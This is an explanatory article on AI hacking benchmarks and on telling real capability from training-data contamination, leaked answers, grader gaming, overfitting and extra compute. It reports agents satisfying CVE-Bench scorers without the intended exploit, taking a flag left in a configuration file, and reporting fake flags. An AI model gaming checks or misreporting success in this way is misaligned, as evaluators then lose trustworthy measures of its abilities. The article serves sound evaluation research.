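# How to tell real hacking ability from contamination, overfitting and extra compute in AI cyber evaluations

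## What hacking tests measure, and what else can raise a score

AI cyber evaluations test how well an AI system can find weaknesses in computer systems and break into them. AI companies run them before releasing a model, government institutes run them to track what the newest models can do, and academic groups publish them as benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that anyone can run on any model. Scores have climbed quickly. In March 2025, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 40 known flaws in web applications to attack, and the best agents succeeded on 13 percent with five tries at each. By February 2026, OpenAI was reporting 90 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex, a figure that *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists beside the earlier scores.

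A good part of that jump surely comes from models getting better at hacking, but other factors may have contributed. OpenAI used only 34 of the 40 tasks, from the first version of the benchmark, and auditors later found problems with how that version judged success. The vulnerabilities in the tasks had also been public since 2024, long enough for descriptions of them to end up in training data. A percentage alone also doesn't show how much compute the model used.

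### How a test works

A language model by itself only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a target and a scaffold (the prompts, tools and control loop that turn a model into an agent). *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement. The agent starts with a short task description and some files. At each step, the model reads the agent's memory and writes a response that includes a command. The scaffold runs the command in the environment and adds the output to the memory. In *Cybench*, the environment is a container running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. The loop repeats until the agent submits an answer or runs out of steps. A scorer, usually a small program, then marks the attempt as a success or a failure.

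Cybench's scorer checks whether the agent submitted the flag, a secret string. In one task, the agent gets a copy of a website's code containing a dummy flag, while the real flag is on a separate running server. The agent has to find the weakness in the copy and then exploit it on the live site. But because the scorer only compares strings, the agent earns the point however it obtained the right one.

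The resulting score measures a model and its scaffold together. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 open-source hacking scaffolds with the same underlying model on the same tasks. One scored 42 points and another 83. Two general-purpose coding agents with very simple prompts beat most of the purpose-built scaffolds. Eight of the 13 scaffolds also reported, on at least one task, a string that only looked like a flag, so a scorer needs to verify what an agent reports.

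### Puzzles, exploits and simulated networks

The simplest test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a hacking puzzle that ends when the solver obtains the flag. CTF competitions for humans go back to the DEF CON hacking conference of 1993, and benchmark builders mostly reuse their puzzles. Cybench, built by Zhang and colleagues, has 40 tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024, covering cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics, exploitation and a miscellaneous category. It grades each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024 the best models, working without hints, solved no task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the independent research group Epoch AI, reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's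 model Claude Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench, scoring so near the attainable maximum that the benchmark could no longer distinguish it from a better model.

A harder kind of test gives the agent a real flaw in real software and requires it to build an exploit, an input or piece of code that uses the flaw to make the software do something it should not. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 past flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The agent gets a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and the benchmark grades its progress on a ladder of 16 rungs. The lowest rungs are reaching the faulty code and triggering the flaw. Higher rungs require controlled reading and writing of memory, first inside V8's protective sandbox and then outside it. The top rung is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can run any code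 on the target. For the rungs above a crash, the scorer sets fresh random secrets in each of three rounds and gives credit only if the exploit works in all three.

Grading by rungs makes a large difference to what the results look like. With 300 turns per run and the best of three runs counted, Mythos Preview triggered 37 of the 41 flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 triggered 27. Anyone counting only those would have called the two models fairly close. But Mythos Preview reached arbitrary code execution on 18 flaws, and GPT-5.5, like the seven other publicly available models in the same set-up, reached it on none. (In OpenAI's own scaffold, GPT-5.5 managed it once.)

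CTF and exploit-building tasks test one skill at a time. A cyber range is a simulated network that an agent must attack through many linked steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The Last Ones has no defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December 2026 two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest range in every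 run they completed.

Four other benchmarks come up often in the research:

- NYU CTF Bench, from Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024), in *NYU CTF Bench*, contains 200 CTF tasks from New York University's CSAW competitions of 2017 to 2023.
- CVE-Bench contains 40 critical flaws in web applications, and the agent succeeds by achieving any one of eight kinds of attack, such as stealing files or logging in as the administrator.
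- CyberGym, from Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, contains 1,507 past flaws in 188 software projects. The agent must write an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one.
- ExploitGym, from Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, contains 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The agent gets an input that triggers the flaw and must turn it into unauthorized code execution.

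### What counts as real capability

Real capability is success that carries over to new tasks of the same kind at a stated cost.

"New" rules out success that depends on having seen the particular task before, but it doesn't rule out all use of memory, since human hackers rely on memory too. Lee and Brumley describe what agents in ExploitBench seemed to draw on as recall of techniques, such as typical patterns for a class of flaw and standard ways of building up control over a program's memory. These techniques can be reused on new flaws, unlike a remembered flag, which only solves the task it came from.

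A test score is stronger evidence about tasks like those in the test than about other kinds of hacking. Epoch AI separates finding a flaw from exploiting one that someone has already found, and thinks the evidence for a leap by Mythos Preview is much stronger for exploiting. A high ExploitBench score is evidence that a model can build V8 exploits when given the patch. It is weaker evidence that the model can find flaws in unfamiliar code, and it doesn't show whether the exploit would work on a machine whose exact software version the attacker doesn't know. Lee and Brumley exclude that last problem from their test.

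The "stated cost" is there because almost any success rate depends on how many attempts the agent gets and on its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt.

### The rival explanations

Suppose a model scores 90 percent on some set of tasks. Apart from skill, there are five things that could have produced the number.

The first suspicion is usually contamination, meaning that the test tasks or their solutions were in the model's training data. A contaminated model can reproduce an answer or follow a method from that data without having to discover either.

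An agent can also find the answer during the test, on the internet or in files left in the environment. This is test-time leakage, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls solution contamination. CAISI points out that it can affect even a benchmark newer than the model, where training-data contamination is impossible. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag accidentally left in a configuration file.

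Grader gaming means satisfying the automatic scorer without doing the intended task. The scorer in CVE-Bench checks the target server for an effect, such as the server going offline. CAISI found that several models produced the required effect without exploiting the intended flaw.

Benchmark overfitting is subtler. Developers tune a model or a scaffold to the tasks or format of a benchmark, and the gains don't carry over to other tasks needing the same skill. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios, in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, that his company's agents passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, through extra training and human expertise. That might be a real gain in skill or it might be overfitting, and the benchmarks that the agents were beating can't settle which. (Slater's own conclusion was that public benchmarks had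 become useless.)

The last explanation is that the model may have had far more compute than its rivals, through longer attempts or more of them.

Compute differs from the other four because a success that took a lot of it is still real. If an agent breaks into a system after 50 million tokens, an attacker with the same money could do it again somewhere else. But unequal budgets can make comparisons misleading. A model with a large budget can look more skilled than an equally skilled model with a small one, and readers who don't know the budget can't tell an expensive ability from a cheap one. In ExploitBench, a run by Mythos Preview cost $204 on average, against $51 for GPT-5.5 and $30 for Claude Opus 4.7, even though all three had the same limit of 300 turns.

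Extra compute can't simply replace skill. In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues gave two models up to six hours per task instead of two. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 15 of 898 tasks, nearly all of them within the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving more tasks well after two hours. Since more time doesn't help every model much, a score that rises with the time budget is itself some evidence of ability.

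### What each explanation predicts

A tester can't tell these explanations apart from a single score, but can by changing the test conditions. The table gives the result to expect if one explanation accounted for all of a high score. "New tasks" were written or disclosed after the model's training data ends. "Altered tasks" are known tasks with details changed so that the old answer fails but the same skill still works. "Offline tasks" are the original tasks without internet access. "Private suites" are comparable tasks that developers have never had the chance to train or tune on.

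| Explanation | New tasks | Altered tasks | Offline tasks | Private suites | Smaller budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real capability at modest cost | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds until the budget gets tight |
| Training-data contamination | Falls | Falls | Holds | Falls | Holds, since recall is cheap |
| Test-time leakage | Falls, until someone posts a solution | Falls if the posted answer no longer fits | Falls, unless the answer is in the environment's own files | Falls, unless those files hold the answer | Mostly holds, since looking things up is cheap |
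| Grader gaming | Holds if the scorer has the same weakness | Holds if the scorer has the same weakness | Mostly holds | Falls only if the scorer is sounder | Mostly holds |
| Benchmark overfitting | Falls, though less if the format is familiar | Mostly holds | Holds | Falls, though less if the format is familiar | Mostly holds |
| Large compute | Holds at the same budget | Holds at the same budget | Holds at the same budget | Holds at the same budget | Falls |

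No single column is enough to tell the causes apart. A drop in score on new tasks is equally consistent with contamination, leakage and overfitting. Removing internet access then helps separate leakage from contamination, because the agent can no longer look up answers online but can still use those stored in the model. Changing the tasks' details helps separate contamination from overfitting, because habits tuned to the benchmark's format will usually still work. Grader gaming can go undetected in all five columns if the same faulty scorer is used throughout. Detecting it requires repairing the scorer or reading the transcript, the full record of what the agent read, wrote and ran.

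New tasks may be harder than old ones, so a lower score on them means little until the tester has some idea how much of the drop is due to difficulty. Agents also use the internet legitimately, to install tools or read manuals, so an agent that doesn't look up answers may still lose a few points offline. A model could also remember a third of its answers and solve the rest with a huge compute budget, so it is useful to estimate how much of the score comes from memory, skill and compute.

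### Why hacking tests are especially exposed

Any benchmark can leak, but security has some habits that make matters worse.

After a CTF competition, competitors and organizers post write-ups to teach others how they solved each task, often including the flag. CAISI notes that many Cybench tasks have write-ups online, and any of these could be in a model's training data or turn up in a search during a test.

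Real flaws are public too. The ones in CVE-Bench come from the National Vulnerability Database, a public US government catalog, and were all published within about six weeks in May and June 2024. CyberGym's come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for automatically testing open-source software. Once a flaw is fixed, the patch shows where it was, and Lee and Brumley mention that many V8 patches even include a small test that triggers the flaw at a basic level. Benchmark builders use published flaws because they need to know that the flaw is real and what a correct solution looks like, so the answers tend to be public before the benchmark exists.

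ExploitGym has no reference exploit for many of its tasks, which Wang and colleagues count as some protection against contamination. But without reference exploits, nobody knows exactly how many of the tasks can be solved. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI they estimated that 60 to 70 percent can be solved with the usual defenses switched off, so a perfect hacker might score only about 65 percent in that setting.

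The third problem is harder to design away, because the skill under test includes finding routes that nobody intended. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 by exploiting the flaw that the task specified. GPT-5.5 captured 210, with 120 through the specified flaw. In many of the other cases, the agent had noticed an easier flaw nearby and used that. Wang and colleagues don't count these cases as successes but consider them an important sign of capability, which seems right, since the agent still found and exploited a flaw. An agent that finds the flag in a misplaced configuration file has also taken an unintended route, but this tells the tester very little about whether it can exploit software. Both agents submit the same string, so the tester can't tell the two cases apart from the flag alone.

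### What hangs on the answer

Test results inform decisions about whether and how to release a model. Several AI companies have safety frameworks that commit them to specific safeguards if a model reaches certain levels of dangerous capability, and hacking is one of the capabilities they track. Many of the scores Epoch AI gathered for its analysis came from companies' assessments of their own models, including Google's Frontier Safety Framework report on Gemini 3 Pro. Governments also want such measurements. Axios reported that US federal agencies had until August 1, 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models.

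Anthropic judged Mythos Preview's hacking ability dangerous enough that it gave the model to selected organizations first, so that they could secure their own software, and backed the effort with up to $100 million in credits. If the scores behind a decision like that came mostly from remembered solutions, the company would be holding back a model that poses little threat to new targets, and the many defenders outside the program would needlessly go without a useful tool.

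Underestimating a model's ability is at least as worrying. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue that a tight budget can make a model look weaker than it is, because the agent may fail only because it ran out of tokens. Models can also score lower because they give up early. In ExploitGym, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, while Opus 4.6 solved 15. The transcripts showed that Opus 4.7 often stopped early after deciding that the flaw couldn't be exploited. A company that relied on the lower score might release the model with lighter safeguards than it needs, and an attacker with a better prompt and more patience could get more out of it than the testers did.

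The same score can contain both kinds of error. Leaked solutions raise it and a small budget lowers it, so the result may look reasonable. The difference between these errors matters for a release decision because a leaked solution doesn't help against a target that nobody has broken into before, whereas an attacker can raise the budget. Similarly, McFadyen and colleagues want results across the whole range of budgets because large budgets help show what a well-funded attacker could do, and small ones what almost anyone could do.

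## Solutions in the training data and how to detect them

Leaked solutions are hard for outside testers to find because the companies with the strongest models don't publish their training data. Testers can still work out how a solution might have got into that data and look for traces of it in the model's output.

### How a solution gets in

Write-ups are the most obvious way for solutions to enter training data, and some developers of hacking agents collect them on purpose. Peng and colleagues list agents whose builders collected write-ups from CTFtime, a site that tracks CTF competitions, and attack methods from HackTricks, a large public collection on GitHub. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers trained it further on 300 write-ups from Hack The Box, a platform where people practice hacking. It matched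 a general-purpose model ten times its size.

Benchmark builders publish their tasks so that others can run them, which can also expose the answers. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) found in *CTFusion* that NYU CTF Bench has an installable Python package that gives direct access to every flag in the benchmark. A crawl of public code could collect such an answer key all at once.

For real flaws, the answer is usually spread across the vulnerability report, the patch and sometimes a published exploit. A model trained on open-source code may also have seen the repaired program. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models' training data may include the projects and vulnerability reports behind CyberGym, but they found limited impact when they compared flaws from before and after the models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates when their training data supposedly ends).

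Solutions can also enter the training data through text written by other models, which is the easiest route to overlook. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes a simple version, in which developers let agents attempt CTF tasks and then train a model on the runs that captured the flag. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, point out that nobody checks how the agent got the flag before the run is used for training. If the agent recited the flag from memory, the next model learns from that run too. The answer could then reach a model whose developers had removed every write-up from their web data.

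### Contamination or ordinary learning

A model can know a great deal about a task without its score being contaminated. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) defines contamination relative to the claim that a score is meant to support. Under this definition, prior access becomes contamination when it lets a model reach the score without using the claimed ability.

It helps to ask how much of a hacking task's solution the model saw in training. A memorized flag is contamination whatever the tester claims to measure. Having seen a full solution, such as a write-up with the flag blacked out, is nearly as bad. The agent still needs some competence with tools to carry out the steps, but it no longer has to work them out.

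If the training data includes a description of the flaw, the effect on the result is harder to judge, because many tests give the agent a description anyway. ExploitBench supplies both a description and the patch, so having seen them in training helps a model little. In a test of finding flaws in unfamiliar code, having seen the description would reveal the answer.

Picking up general technique from training data counts as ordinary learning, because the technique carries over to new targets. So the 300 Hack The Box write-ups were teaching material for a test on other machines, but they would contaminate a test on the machines they describe.

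Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types by the countermeasure each one gets around. The hacking examples in the table illustrate their scheme.

| Type | What reaches the model | Example in a hacking test | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The task or its answer, in any wording | The benchmark's own files, flags included | Keeping the tasks private |
| Derivative | The material behind the task | A vulnerability report from before the benchmark existed | Checking where the material came from |
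| Temporal | An event that settled the answer after someone wrote the task | A later patch for a flaw that was unknown at the time | Using flaws that were still undisclosed at the model's cutoff |
| Distributional | Many other tasks with the same pattern | A new puzzle built on a very common trick | Changing the details while keeping the skill |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | A flag left in the environment | Isolating the agent and reading transcripts |

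The usual remedy for each type of contamination does not fix the type listed below it. A private test set, often the first remedy people try, addresses only direct contamination. Angulo and colleagues name cybersecurity among the fields where derivative contamination is endemic.

One way to separate direct from derivative contamination is to ask whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. By this test, write-ups of reused CTF tasks seem to count as derivative, even though they contain the answer to the exact task, because hiding the benchmark wouldn't have removed a write-up posted years earlier. Whichever label applies, a benchmark builder can't fix the problem by hiding the files.

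The distributional type of contamination is the most debatable one for hacking. Peng and colleagues object that removing identifying names from test machines, as one group did, can't erase a model's memory of how to exploit the kinds of flaws those machines contain. But a real attacker would use that memory too. It seems fairer to call it contamination only if the model fails once the details change, and Angulo and colleagues want testers to measure how much such changes affect the model before drawing a conclusion.

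Very few developers report this kind of information. Two outside coders used the scheme to grade 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. They often disagreed about the grades, and an author settled the disputes. In the final grades, only 5 percent of the documents fully reported what had been done about direct contamination, and none addressed all five types.

### Searching the training data

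Whoever holds the training data can search it. The usual method looks for n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words), that the task and the training data share. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, use runs of 13 tokens and compute

η = (13-token runs in the text that also occur in the training data) ÷ (all 13-token runs in the text)

A task description of 200 tokens contains 188 such runs. If 30 of them appear in the training data, η is about 16 percent. Shi and colleagues count a text as unseen if η is below 20 percent, whereas an earlier benchmark used a threshold of 80 percent. Some overlap is normal. The texts that Shi and colleagues accepted as unseen overlapped with the training data by 5 percent on average, and the code samples by 9 percent.

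This n-gram search misses reworded test questions. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on such questions raised a model with 13 billion parameters to the level of GPT-4. The search can also miss solutions to CTF tasks, because a write-up may share hardly any sentences with the task description, and the flag may be shorter than 13 tokens. A sensible search would also cover the exact flag and the names of the task and the competition.

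Outsiders can run such a search only on the few models with public training data, such as the OLMo 2 family, which Shi and colleagues used.

Benchmark builders can put a canary string, which is a long random string, in every file. Developers can then drop any document that contains it from their training data. Testers can also ask a trained model to complete the string, which it could hardly do without having seen it. Peng and colleagues report that XBOW, a company that builds hacking agents, put canaries in a set of 104 tasks it had commissioned from security firms.

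A canary string can only help detect training on files that contain it. Someone who solves a task and blogs about it has no reason to copy the string, and a write-up older than the benchmark can't contain it. A model's training data might therefore include a solution to every task but no copy of the canary.

### Asking the model to recite the answer

A tester without access to the training data can question the model. In the simplest version, the tester takes away all tools and files, names the task, and asks for the flag or the patch. In another, the tester quotes the beginning of a task and checks whether the model continues it word for word. Both need only ordinary access to the model, which is all most outsiders have.

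The clearest published example comes from software engineering. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks based on real repairs to open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its fix. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* gave the company's reasons for no longer reporting scores on the benchmark. The best scores had risen slowly over the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent.

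OpenAI first became suspicious because its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a new parameter with a particular name, which the bug report didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it, both of which were in the project's release notes.

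OpenAI then automated the questioning. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, the description, the tests and the correct patch, and had 15 turns to get a target model to reveal what it remembered. GPT-5 could change the instructions and its questions, and could write the first words of the target's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new detail about the task the target had revealed. Because GPT-5 knew the answer and might have given it away, a second judge checked the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI also reviewed the examples it published by hand.

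OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview and found strong signs of exposure in all three. Given only a task's ID, Gemini reproduced details of the description and the patch, including the line numbers. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Given a snippet of a task description, GPT-5.2 produced what OpenAI calls the exact patch, which is a slight overstatement. The new condition is right, but the model put it before the step that fills in a missing username, while the real patch puts it after that step.

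OpenAI doesn't give the share of the 500 tasks that each model could recite, so the audit shows exposure in all three models but not how widespread it was. The same procedure found rarer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI now recommends, and none included a complete patch.

Recitation looks much weaker as a way to tell whether a particular text was in the training data. Shi and colleagues tried guided instruction, a standard version of the method, on models whose training data they could check, and it did no better than chance. The two results are compatible. OpenAI was looking for any tasks that a model could recite, and its questioner had the answer and could try many times. Shi and colleagues had to classify every text, and their models had at most 32 billion parameters and had often been trained on a text only once or twice.

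### From patches to flags

Recitation tests should work better on CTF tasks than on coding tasks. A good programmer can often derive a patch from the bug report, so a correct patch is weak evidence that a model memorized it, and OpenAI had to look for incidental details such as comments and line numbers. A flag is mostly arbitrary, so a model that produces the right one without the task's files has almost certainly seen it. The questioner also can't leak hints about the flag if it isn't told the flag, and it doesn't need to be, because a simple program can compare the strings afterwards.

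Some flags are guessable, though. Many are short phrases with digits in place of letters, and the phrase may be a joke about the trick that solves the task. Models also often invent flags, so only an exact match should count. A tester could estimate the rate of lucky guesses by asking the model for flags from unpublished tasks.

Memorization is harder to detect in exploit-building tasks. ExploitBench generates new secrets in every round, so a contaminated model would be remembering a method rather than a fixed flag. Two people who exploit the same flaw will write different code, so the tester would have to look for the quirks of a particular published exploit, much as OpenAI did with code comments. Some models may also refuse to discuss an exploit for safety reasons, and a refusal isn't evidence for or against memorization.

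OpenAI's other clue, success on tasks that should be impossible, might take little effort to use in hacking tests. Lee and colleagues found 26 tasks in NYU CTF Bench with set-up faults, including 9 with missing files for the task's container and 5 with incomplete task files. If the missing files are essential, a model that submits the right flag for the unrepaired task must have got it from somewhere other than the task.

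### Measuring how familiar a text looks

Membership inference tries to tell whether a text was in the training data from the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. A model tends to find text from its training less surprising than other text. The simplest score for a text *x* with *N* tokens is the average log-probability of each token given the ones before it:

s(x) = (1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

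The tester picks a threshold and counts the text as seen if its score is above that threshold. Min-K% Prob, a well-known refinement from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), averages only over the *k* percent of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. The idea is that an unseen text will usually contain a few words with very low probability under the model, and a text from the training data is less likely to.

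Methods for detecting whether a model saw a text in training don't work very well. Shi and colleagues tested 18 of them and measured each by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best methods averaged 0.68, and Min-K% got 0.66. Purpose-built math problems were an exception, with AUCs of around 0.9 for the better methods on two of the three sets. The AUC for Python code was 0.59. The study included no CTF tasks, and it's hard to say how well the methods would work on them, because CTF tasks are purpose-built like the math problems but consist largely of code.

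These methods need the token probabilities, which companies don't always expose. They also need a fair set of unseen texts for comparison, which is hard to get. If a tester compares CTF tasks from 2019 with tasks from 2026, the two groups will differ in the software they mention and in their style of puzzle design, so a program could tell them apart without using the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *CheckMIABench* that such "blind" programs can far outperform published membership tests on the tests' own benchmarks. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching their seen and unseen texts for things like date and vocabulary, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, rising in some cases and falling in others.

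Combining the weak signals from many tasks helps somewhat. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three methods that give one verdict for a whole dataset. Across 25 models, the verdicts were right in 201 of 335 checks. The most useful method gave false alarms unless it had a closely matched comparison set that the model had not seen. Another, which generates its own comparison texts, had too little data even with 2,000 documents, far more than the 40 tasks in Cybench.

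The effect of such small numbers can be estimated. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest share of seen tasks that a test can reliably detect:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 ÷ (e × √m)

Here *m* is the number of tasks, and *e* is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen tasks, measured in standard deviations. "Reliably" means an 80 percent chance of detection with a 5 percent rate of false alarms. If the scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.68 corresponds to an *e* of about 0.66. On a benchmark with 40 tasks, about 60 percent of them would have to be in the training data for the test to detect contamination reliably. With the 200 tasks of NYU CTF Bench, the figure is 27 percent, and with CyberGym's 1,507 flaws it is about 10 percent. These numbers are rough because Shihab and colleagues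 found that the approximation behind the formula breaks down when there are few tasks. Still, a developer who reports "no evidence of contamination" on a small benchmark may have used a test that had little chance of finding any.

### Comparing solve rates

A tester can also compare a model's solve rates on benchmark tasks with and without public write-ups. This method works on any model and uses the scores directly, so the tester doesn't need to establish what the model remembers.

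A task that hundreds of teams solved will probably attract more write-ups than one that nobody solved, so the tasks with write-ups would be easier even for a model that had read none of the write-ups. A fair comparison needs tasks with and without write-ups that are similarly difficult, perhaps matched by how long the first human team took to solve them. The search for write-ups also has to be thorough, or some tasks labelled "clean" will have write-ups that the search missed.

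In the closest published comparison, agents built by Lee and colleagues solved 14.4 percent of the old tasks in NYU CTF Bench and 6.3 percent of tasks in live competitions. The live tasks came from different contests and may have been harder, which could explain the gap.

Lee and colleagues also instructed the agent to rely on its own reasoning and not use any prior knowledge of the task. With two models and 180 old tasks each, the number of solved tasks fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. They conclude that a significant part of the original success probably came from contamination. That is possible, but the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using general knowledge that they were entitled to use, and a difference of 14 tasks could partly be luck. It is also impossible to check that a model obeyed. Angulo and colleagues refuse to count such instructions as a control for this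 kind of reason, since the result would depend on whether the tested system complied.

### What a recited flag proves

If a model with no tools or files produces a long, unguessable flag, the flag was in its training data in some form. A failure to produce it proves much less, because the model may have read the write-up and retained the trick but not the string. A different question might also have brought the string out, which is why OpenAI allowed 15 turns per task. Shihab and colleagues formalize the general point that if seen and unseen tasks lead to the same behavior under a given test, no analysis of the results can separate them, however many tasks there are. For closed models, Angulo and colleagues think the honest entry under direct contamination is often "unknown".

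Proof that a model saw a task's solution in training doesn't show that its score depended on it. The model may have memorized the flag of a task it could have solved anyway. Milner and colleagues ran six recent models on 240 public CTF tasks and recorded where each flag first appeared. The models captured 1,056 flags, 127 of which first appeared in the model's own reasoning. Human reviewers judged that the model had worked out 115 of these and recalled 9, which is less than 1 percent of all captured flags.

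This is reassuring about memorized flags, but less so about memorized solutions. A model that remembers a write-up and follows its steps will get the flag from the target itself, and its transcript may look just like that of a model that worked out the solution.

OpenAI argues that exposure during training raised scores on SWE-bench Verified. The argument is strongest for tasks where the hidden tests required something the bug report didn't mention, because the model needed information from elsewhere to pass them. It is weaker for ordinary tasks, because a widely discussed fix may be easier to make as well as easier to remember.

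The ideal experiment would train two copies of a model, one with the solutions in its training data and one without, and compare their scores. Shihab and colleagues did something similar with a very small model and five pairs of training runs, but they measured how visible the exposure was, not how much it raised the score. Nobody outside the AI companies could run this experiment on a leading model.

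An outsider can exclude the tasks whose flags the model can recite and score it on the rest. Suppose a model solves 36 of 40 tasks and can recite the flags of 10 of those 36. Without those 10, it solved 26 of 30, so its score drops only from 90 percent to 87. If it had solved only 16 of the 40, including the same 10, its score would drop from 40 percent to 20. But some of the other 30 tasks may also have been in the training data, even if questioning the model didn't reveal it. To avoid this problem, a tester needs tasks that the model can't have seen, or old ones altered so that the remembered solution no longer works.

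## Testing on flaws and competitions newer than the model

A model can't have memorized the answer to a task that didn't exist when its training data ended. So a tester can score the model on tasks from before and after its knowledge cutoff and check how much worse it does on the newer ones.

### The gap between old and new tasks

For a single model, the gap is

G = S(old) − S(new)

where S(old) is the percentage of pre-cutoff tasks that the model solves and S(new) is the percentage of post-cutoff tasks. A model that solves 80 percent of the old tasks and 50 percent of the new ones has a gap of 30 points. Memory explains all 30 points only if the two sets would be equally difficult for a model that had seen neither. If the new tasks are harder, part of the gap is just difficulty. If they are easier, a contaminated model might show no gap at all.

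A small gap therefore needs as much care as a large one. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for penetration testing (authorized attacks that look for weaknesses in a system), found that models did not score consistently higher on flaws disclosed before their cutoffs. It concluded that exposure to public information had little effect on the scores. That may be right, but the newer group also included undisclosed flaws and flaws with no entry in the public CVE catalog, which may have been easier than the older ones.

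The gap also averages over old tasks whose solutions were never public, and Wang and colleagues say such tasks are common in ExploitGym. If only a quarter of a benchmark's old tasks have public solutions, and memory raises the solve rate on those by 40 points, the gap would be 10 points.

Adding a second model can help with the problem of difficulty. For models A and B, the difference in gaps is

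D = G(A) − G(B)

If the new tasks' extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, subtracting B's drop from A's cancels it out. Suppose A falls from 80 to 50 percent and B from 40 to 30. The difference between the drops, D, is 20 points, so difficulty doesn't explain 20 of the 30 points A lost. The ideal B is a model whose training data ended before either set of tasks was published, because its drop can only come from difficulty. If both models' training data included the old tasks, D shows only which model benefited more.

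### GPT-6 Astra on old and new V8 flaws

OpenAI ran this kind of comparison in September 2026. Its model GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, the test of building exploits for known V8 flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites "contamination concerns" as the reason for building a second version of the test, with 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. The model's developer page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026.

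OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example of what caused the concern. In one of the old tasks, Astra was given the description and patch for a 2023 V8 flaw and failed to build a working exploit. It then recalled a different V8 flaw, from 2024, and used that to reach arbitrary code execution. The same attack could work against a very old browser, but not against an up-to-date one.

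Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench in mid-May 2026, after Astra's cutoff, so the benchmark's files probably weren't the source of any contamination. But the flaws were older, so Astra could still have learned about them elsewhere.

The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, has scores on both versions for Astra and for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | ExploitBench | ExploitBench (June–August 2026) |
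|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41 older V8 flaws | 20 V8 flaws from after Astra's cutoff |
| What earns credit | Any of the 16 rungs, combined over five attempts | Arbitrary code execution only |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 11.5% (5.5% with a 300-turn limit) |

OpenAI calls Sol's 5.5 percent an artifact of the 300-turn limit, so 11.5 percent is the fairer figure. Astra's gap is then 61 points and Sol's is 67, so D is −6. The two tests use different measures, so this result is only weak evidence that memory inflated the older model's score slightly more.

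The old test gives partial credit for each flaw, equal to the share of the 16 rungs that the model reached in any of its five attempts, and full credit if it reached code execution even once. A model that reached 12 rungs on every flaw but never reached code execution would score 75 percent on the old test and zero on the new one, even without contamination. This difference in scoring could explain most of Sol's 67-point fall.

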